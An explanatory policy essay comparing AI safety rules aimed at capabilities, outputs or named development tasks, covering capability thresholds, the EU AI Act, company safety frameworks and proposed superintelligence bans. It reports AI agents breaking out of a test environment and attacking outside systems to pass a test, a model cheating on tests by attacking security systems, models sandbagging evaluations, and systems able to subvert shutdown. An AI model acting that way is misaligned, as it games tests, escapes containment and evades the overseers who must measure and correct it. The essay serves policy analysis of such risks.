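# Whether AI safety rules should target capabilities, outputs or named development tasks

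## What can an AI safety rule be aimed at?

AI safety rules are laws, treaties and company policies meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. A rule can apply to what an AI system is able to do, to what it produces or what people use it for, or to particular steps in building it. The European Union already has laws about abilities and uses. Rules about development steps are newer, and they have drawn attention because AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones.

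Suppose a laboratory is training a new model by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score, called the reward signal, strongly influences how the finished model behaves. The laboratory has its current model write the scoring programs and adjust them when progress stalls. Every Friday a researcher reads a summary of the week's changes and approves it.

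Suppose an AI model writes the rewards used to train its successor. Under a capability rule, a regulator would ask what the successor can do, such as whether it can break into computer networks, regardless of who wrote the rewards. Under an output rule, the regulator would have no case until one of the models did something harmful or somebody put it to a forbidden use. Under a named-task rule that lists reward design, the arrangement could be unlawful from the first day, even if the successor proved weak and harmless.

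Much would then depend on the Friday summary. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the United Kingdom, would ban anyone from setting out to give certain research tasks, including the design and modification of reward mechanisms, to an AI acting with "material autonomy". Under the draft, an AI has that autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A researcher who approves the changes after a week of training has not approved them in advance, so the laboratory would probably be breaking the law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons.

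### The three targets

A safety rule can target a model's capabilities, as Executive Order 14110 did. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, and his successor revoked it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the order's definition, which covered broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities. Rules of this type often set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a duty begins or a system becomes forbidden.

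An output rule concerns what a system produces, does or is for. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, but a developer may still sell the underlying model for other purposes. An article in the National Law Review proposes that regulators identify conduct that must not occur, such as an AI system leaving its permitted environment, entering other systems without authorization or misleading the people who oversee it. Each firm would have to show how it prevents that conduct.

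A named-task rule forbids or restricts listed steps in AI research and development, regardless of their results. As an example of a restriction, the same article suggests that firms should require documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor.

One statute can have more than one target. ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system by capability, as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The list of research tasks comes a few clauses later and has its own offence.

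### Target, trigger and duty

A rule also needs a trigger, the fact that brings a developer or system under it, and a duty, what the developer must then do or not do. Readers of AI laws often mistake the trigger for the target. The 2023 executive order targeted dangerous capabilities, and its duty was to report to the government on models that had them. Until the Department of Commerce wrote detailed technical conditions, the trigger was training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

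The EU's AI Act similarly combines a compute threshold with a capability standard, but links them more loosely. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

Someone who objects that compute is only a proxy for danger, and a poor measure of it, is criticizing a rule's trigger and may still accept its target. Separating the two is also useful in practice, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists.

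People can get around a numerical trigger by keeping the number below it. In a summary of a series of expert workshops, the policy researchers Toner and Fist compared such triggers to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They expected AI developers to find similarly creative ways of counting compute.

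A named-task rule can apply whenever someone performs the task. A doctoral student who lets one small model tune another small model's rewards could then come under the same rule as the largest laboratory, unless the drafter adds a minimum size. ControlAI's definition of automated research contains no such minimum.

### Where each kind of rule takes hold

Building a large model takes many months, and the three kinds of rule apply at different points in the process. The table lists the usual stages. In practice they overlap, and developers repeat some of them.

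| Stage | What happens | Capability rule | Output rule | Named-task rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff collect, filter and generate training material | Can require the removal of dangerous material | Little to act on yet | Can stop an AI from generating data to improve AI systems |
| Architecture | Researchers choose the structure of the network | No model to test | Little to act on yet | Can stop an AI from choosing the design |
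| Pre-training | The network learns general patterns from a very large body of data | Compute triggers apply; developers can test unfinished versions | Little to act on yet | Can stop an AI from running or optimising the training |
| Reinforcement learning | Training strengthens behaviour that scores well | Can forbid rewards for dangerous skills | Covers harmful acts by the model during training | Can stop an AI from designing the rewards |
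| Evaluation | Testers measure abilities and behaviour | Main point of application | Covers harmful acts during tests | Can stop an AI from designing or running the tests |
| Internal use | Staff put the model to work, including on AI research | Applies if the rule reaches unreleased models | Applies if the rule reaches use inside the company | Can stop staff from using the model as an autonomous researcher |
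| Release | Customers gain access | Can block release or attach conditions | Main point of application | Mostly too late, since the development work is over |

A capability rule depends on measurement, so it relies mainly on evaluating models, but drafters can also impose duties earlier in development. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to prescribe precautions against improvement in four skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to screen training data and make sure that training does not reward those skills. Like the task list, these precautions govern the reward signal, but they depend on what it rewards rather than who devised it. A reward for hacking would breach them even if a person wrote every line of it, while a reward for writing better poetry could fall under the task list if an AI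 devised it unsupervised.

Output rules take effect late, and an AI system can cause harm before it is released. The National Law Review article describes how more than 1,200 AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems to pass a test. An output rule that applied only once a system was sold to customers would not have covered this incident.

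Internal use deserves more attention than older frameworks gave it, because a laboratory may do its most important work with models that no customer has seen. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The speed-up came from unreleased internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

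### Lists, general clauses and bad fits

Every rule fits its purpose imperfectly. A sign at a swimming pool might forbid running, diving and ball games. This rule is over-inclusive because it covers harmless conduct, such as a trained diver diving into the deep end when nobody else is in the pool. It is also under-inclusive because it does not forbid pushing a friend in backwards, which can cause serious injury.

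The manager could instead post a single sentence, "Do nothing that endangers anyone." This is a general clause, a prohibition defined by purpose or effect rather than by a list of items. It would prohibit the push but not the dive. However, swimmers would have to guess what the lifeguard will count as dangerous, and some lifeguards may be stricter than others. A list gives more warning and leaves less to judgment, but it misses whatever its author failed to think of.

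A rule can also ban a broad class of activity and list examples of it. A sign that bans "running, diving and ball games" has a closed list, which covers only those items. If the sign banned "dangerous behaviour, including running, diving and ball games", the list would be open, and the ban would extend to other dangerous behaviour. ControlAI's draft uses an open list. Its six groups of research tasks follow the words "including, in particular", so a court could apply the ban to an unlisted task if that task counted as AI research that an autonomous system was carrying out to a substantial extent.

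Whether a rule joins its criteria with "or" or "and" affects whether it covers too many models or too few. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used each in turn. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The final version covered a model trained from scratch only if it passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the "or" guarded against covering too few models, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less compute. The "and" guarded against covering too many, since falling prices would otherwise bring models that were cheap to train under the law.

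### Methods, results and management

Scholars of regulation have an older way of sorting rules, by what the regulator orders a firm to do. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set it out in a 2003 article on what they called management-based regulation. A regulator can prescribe methods, such as fitting a certain filter in every factory. It can set a performance standard, such as a limit on chimney emissions, and let the firm choose how to meet it. Or it can require the firm to study its own hazards, write a management plan and keep to it, while inspectors check the planning. Coglianese and Lazer thought management duties most promising where firms differ considerably and regulators have trouble measuring results.

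The three targets only partly fit the categories of prescribed methods and performance standards. Named-task rules belong with prescribed methods, although they rule out one way of building a model and leave the others open. Output rules are performance standards. Capability rules resemble performance standards too, since a developer may build a model however it likes so long as the result stays under the limit, but the regulator measures what the model could do and has to act before the model produces any harmful output.

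Management systems are a kind of duty rather than a target, and a drafter can attach them to any of the three targets. The National Law Review article recommends one modeled on American financial regulation, which requires broker-dealers to name the individuals who supervise their automated systems. A firm with a highly autonomous AI would appoint a senior person with the authority to pause it, and keep written procedures for monitoring it and escalating problems to human reviewers.

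The article argues for leaving methods to firms because technical rules quickly fall behind a technology that improves itself. This is a serious problem for any list of forbidden tasks. But performance standards also have a problem, because they work best where a regulator can observe a failure, punish it and expect better next time. If a system escapes human control, there may not be a next time.

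### How much AI research AI already does

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing AI systems. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point.

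Companies most often describe their progress by the share of code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company's figure for May was over 80%. As of April 2026, AI generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still reported the 75% figure in late October.

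These numbers are hard to interpret because Anthropic's prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or state how much of the code is used without human correction. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) makes both points, and adds that the 90% comes from internal records that no outsider has verified. Anthropic also sells a programming tool, which the figure helps advertise.

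More importantly for a named-task rule, the share of code does not show who decided what to build. In August, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index put the share of research work that Claude "leads" at only 26%. The prospectus describes Claude running experiments, generating training data, automating evaluations and safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. All of these tasks have counterparts in ControlAI's list, but whether the draft would forbid them depends on how much people still direct the work.

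The best outside evidence on how much AI is accelerating AI development at Anthropic comes from METR. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most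 informative.

Anthropic has since gone further than METR did. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. It based this on the models it expects to have and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. This threshold does not fit neatly into any of the three targets because it measures the speed of a whole research programme.

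Anthropic is also considering a rule closer to a named-task restriction. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company does not expect it will be safe to let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it is studying a policy change that would keep people in charge of that work.

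## How do capability thresholds work, and how well can capabilities be measured?

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has reached it. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold by comparing models with one another, while the large AI companies' safety policies describe particular dangerous skills.

### The European Union's route

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, those that can handle many kinds of task, on models with "systemic risk". A model enters that class in steps:

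1. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve.
2. Article 51 classifies a model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk.
3. The same article contains the presumption, described earlier, for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
4. The developer must notify the European Commission, and can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.
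5. If the classification stands, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, favours a definition that moves with the field, because a fixed threshold that initially covers a handful of models soon covers hundreds. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission change the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. However, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be just as dangerous after several stronger models had appeared, yet under a relative standard its developer could argue that it had fallen behind the frontier.

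Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice. The Code narrows systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They must also use "state of the art" methods to model how each risk could lead to harm, but the Code does not define those methods and experts have not agreed on them (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Engineers can list the ways a nuclear plant might fail and estimate the odds of each, but nobody has such a list for a system that can attempt almost any task. Much of what European law requires therefore depends on the frameworks companies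 write for themselves.

### What the companies' thresholds say

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose. The table gives the key words from the versions it examines, with some detail added from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and a "zero-day exploit" is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

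| Risk | Anthropic (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Lower level: can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons. Upper level: can help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole production cycle itself | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
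| Cyber | None | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", with the same scale of harm |
| Automated AI research | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

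OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result. One model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. In an earlier policy, Anthropic warned that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but put off setting a threshold. It dropped the category in February 2026 without having set one.

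OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. Its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

### Thresholds reached in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. A comparison of two models from that April shows how much a company's response can depend on whether it has a threshold at all. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, did so in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5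 as High, added safeguards, set up a restricted-access programme and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues observe that Anthropic's policy triggered no response to Mythos Preview's stronger performance because it had no cyber threshold.

The most serious declaration so far concerned OpenAI's Astra. In August the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Before reaching a final view, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI published its final view on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

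Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently publicized serious flaws in a browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective environment and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

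Because of the declaration, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents' breakout in the Hugging Face incident described earlier, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. On 3 September it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its first model at the Critical level.

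The halt was partial, since smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The framework permits further development once OpenAI has specified safeguards it judges adequate. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company promised to have government agencies and independent organizations test Astra before release, which gave outsiders some view of the evidence but no power over the decision.

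For automated research, the main declaration came in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress. In biology, companies have acted mostly out of precaution rather than on proof. Anthropic has treated its leading models as past its lower threshold since May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence". By July 2026, neither company had declared that a model had crossed its upper biological threshold.

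### How precise is the wording?

Anthropic has had trouble applying its own biological thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it could not be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. The upper threshold, taken "at face value", would cover Opus 4.7 and "many models already", since they give significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed it, because the literal reading did not match the danger the policy was about. It said it would probably revise the wording. The company may well be right about the danger, but an outsider who read only the policy could have reached the opposite conclusion.

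Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organization SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a good framework states a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. For each sign of danger, such as a model scoring above a certain level on a test, it also requires a named safeguard to reach a certain level of effectiveness.

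Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so limits on what is possible do not fully explain the low scores.

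The scores measure written commitments, and a company might behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The grading also involved judgment, and the comparison with aviation and nuclear power holds a young field to a high standard. The documents still matter because California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, and a vague framework makes a breach hard to prove.

### Putting thresholds on one scale

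Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' different wordings into minimum thresholds that an outside auditor could check. They use one method for automated research and another for deliberate misuse.

For automated research, the paper proposes a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all in effect accepted, which is progress at five times the trend for at least three months. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubled rate of progress, which it explains as two years' worth of progress in one. OpenAI's faster measure is five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which the paper takes to mean three. A company that doubles its pace for a year makes 24 months' progress in 12, and one that moves at five times the pace for three months makes 15 months' progress in 3. Both end up 12 months ahead of the old trend. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" is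 loose enough to fit the proposed threshold.

One measure of AI progress uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. The rate of progress is the points gained between two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between their releases.

Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, which gives the baseline:

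(138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.36 points a year

Mythos scored 161. Its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so the authors went back to Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.58 points a year

The second rate is 2.66 times the first, so Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, but by less than the proposed threshold of five times. To reach that threshold over the same 134 days, Mythos would have needed a score of about 175.

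The two companies' thresholds match only in the amount of extra progress, and they can give different results. Suppose automation doubles a company's pace of progress, and the new pace holds for ten years. The company meets Anthropic's threshold in the first year but never meets the common threshold, because its ratio stays at two. The common threshold is intended as a minimum, and companies are free to adopt a stricter one, but a minimum that a lasting doubling doesn't trigger would be a weak safeguard for a regulator.

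The calculation has practical limits too. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different selection of tests, and the paper had to use approximate scores from a published document. A company could lower its measured rate of progress by delaying a release. A rising score cannot show whether the gain came from AI researchers, human researchers or extra computing power, though the paper argues that unusually fast progress may deserve extra precautions whatever its cause.

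For misuse, the method starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from each success. Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. The authors assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and suppose that public access to a model like Mythos would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. They put the success rate of those attempts at 60%, from the six successes in ten on the simulated network, and the damage at $4 million each:

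5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion. The paper compares this with the $1 billion figure that California law uses for damage from a single catastrophic incident. To get below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. An auditor could try to measure whether a developer has met that target, which makes the otherwise vague promise of "trusted access" more specific.

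The total is much less useful for deciding which models are dangerous. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still cause $49.9 billion of harm a year, so a $1 billion limit would apply to models far weaker than the ones that worry the companies. The authors also chose most of the inputs themselves and left out AI's benefits to defenders. Their proposed cyber threshold depends on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all within 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), not on the dollar figure.

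The method cannot yet produce a threshold for biology. Making a biological weapon takes a series of steps, from choosing an agent to obtaining materials, preparing it and releasing it. AI models are already strong on the early steps, which depend on information. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. But the later steps need physical materials and laboratory skill, and no widely accepted test covers all the steps. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that analysts have almost no real cases to check their estimates against. The paper therefore describes what a biological threshold would need without proposing a number.

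### Showing that an ability is absent

A model that completes a simulated attack once has shown that it can do so, but repeated failure shows only that the model did not succeed on those attempts with those tools. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for some models that failed all ten attempts. Ten failures are too few to establish that, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

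Results also depend on how much effort the testers allow. On the simulated network, performance rose by up to 59% as the budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The AI Security Institute first reported three complete attacks in ten for Mythos Preview and later reported six. If a threshold does not fix the budget, the developer can choose a small one.

To find out the most a model can do, OpenAI tests it with the most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that help a model plan and use tools. Its framework still treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Someone may later find a better way to use the same model, and its developer cannot recall the model if its files are already public.

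Tests can become too easy as well. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed that its abilities exceeded what the test could measure, but not by how much. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. By May 2026 this measure was also close to its limit, because the test set contained few tasks that leading models could not do. Such tests can still show that a model has passed a modest threshold, but they are little use for showing that it remains below a high one.

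A model may also perform worse on a test than it would in real conditions, which researchers call sandbagging. It may recognize that it is being tested, and developers report that this awareness is growing in recent models. In Anthropic's trials of biological expertise, Claude Opus 4 improved the scores of experts' plans by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the warning level of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. It may have been worse at the task, or it may have recognized the trial and held back. The samples were also small enough that the difference could be chance, and the published results give no margin of error.

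The same doubt applies to tests of whether a model will misbehave. OpenAI gave Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks and tempting chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognized the temptations as traps would produce the same result.

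It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, so the effect of weak tests depends on who has the burden of proof. They benefit the developer if a regulator must show that a model is dangerous, but lead to more caution if the developer must show that it is safe. The AI Act puts the burden on developers whose models exceed the compute figure. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in August, when it tightened controls because it could not rule out the Critical level.

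### Finding out too late

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer that confirms a dangerous ability already has the dangerous system on its computers. An employee could misuse it, thieves could steal it, or the model could take harmful actions on its own. The problem would be worst under a ban on superintelligence, because the first positive test might mean that the banned system already existed.

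Thresholds based on the pace of research can trigger even later. OpenAI's framework defines its Critical level for self-improvement by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is five-fold progress sustained for several months, so a company that waited for it would already have gone through months of the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to control. The common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because it registers a jump in ability only once the new model is out and can already help build the next one.

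Developers can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions and acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI's framework allows the company to test a model partway through development if it expects severe risks before release. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. It says it did this for biology in June 2025 and applied the same principle to Astra. Stelling and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into every threshold, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

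The simulated network attack shows that measuring partial progress can give early warning. No Claude model completed the attack before Mythos, so the completion rate jumped from none to six in ten. The average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 11 of 32 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Opus 4.6 in February and 22 for Mythos in April. But a partial score can hide important differences. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps, yet it completed the attack only a third as often as Mythos.

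A safety margin must also allow for the pace of development. Mythos was released only 61 days after Opus 4.6. OpenAI needed several weeks to strengthen its protections for Astra, even though it had been working on cyber safeguards since February. If safeguards take two months to prepare, and abilities can change as much in that time as they did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, a warning that comes one model before the dangerous one may leave no time to spare.

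Developers can take some precautions without waiting for a test result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them. These measures make it less important to know exactly when a model crosses a threshold. But they can also fail, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so they can back up measurement but not replace it.

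OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed a measure that could give warning during training. It suggests that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each threshold and, at the first one, that people could still monitor the model.

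Perplexity is attractive because a developer can calculate it throughout pre-training, long before it has a finished model to test for hacking or virology skills. But perplexity doesn't directly measure either skill. Two models that predict text equally well could have very different capabilities, especially if one has had much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures to encourage a shared measure, but they come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

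## Can a law ban superintelligence by what it could do?

The thresholds described so far lead to tests, safeguards or delays. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban AI that crosses a capability threshold, with long prison sentences for violators. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States, and Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI in the United Kingdom.

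Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American one remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. The bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In late November Burnham called instead for international agreement on four "guardrails":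 human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

### Human-level or superhuman?

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. In a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

The American sponsors set a much lower threshold when they announced their bill on 3 September. Under Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

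One objection is that the human-comparison test would also ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual work. A system would only have to match people, and only on a broad range of tasks, which could be far fewer than all tasks. Someone might support a permanent ban on machines that nobody could control and still want a human-level system for medical research. A supporter could reply that human level is the right place to stop, because a company could run thousands of copies of a human-level AI researcher and soon have something much stronger. That is a reasonable argument for banning AGI, but then the bill's title understates what the bill would ban.

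The sponsors had changed their description by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed" and "most domains" instead of a broad range. The table shows both descriptions alongside section 3 of the UK draft.

| | US summary, 3 September | US press release, 23 September | UK draft, section 3 |
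|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance | None |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" | None required |
| Power | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | Can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or get round the state's authorities |
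| Easily modified systems | Included in the human-comparison test | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both American descriptions are summaries for the public. A court would apply the bill's own text, where the differences between them would matter a great deal. The word "exceeds" excludes a system that only equals people. Dropping "undermining" removes another problem, since effective propaganda can undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

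The later wording still does not specify which people the system must outperform. A model might beat the average adult in nearly every field but lose to a specialist in each. How to count domains is also a choice, because medicine could be one domain or fifty. A drafter could name a comparison group, such as the median professional in each listed occupation, and set the tests. Developers would then know where the limit was, but they could also train their models to stay just under it.

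The sponsors were also inconsistent about systems that can resist being switched off. The 3 September press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. Under the one-page summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. The difference matters to developers because the agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a system covered by the ban could be destroyed rather than modified. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors had not yet released the full text on 3 September.

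### The British test of state power

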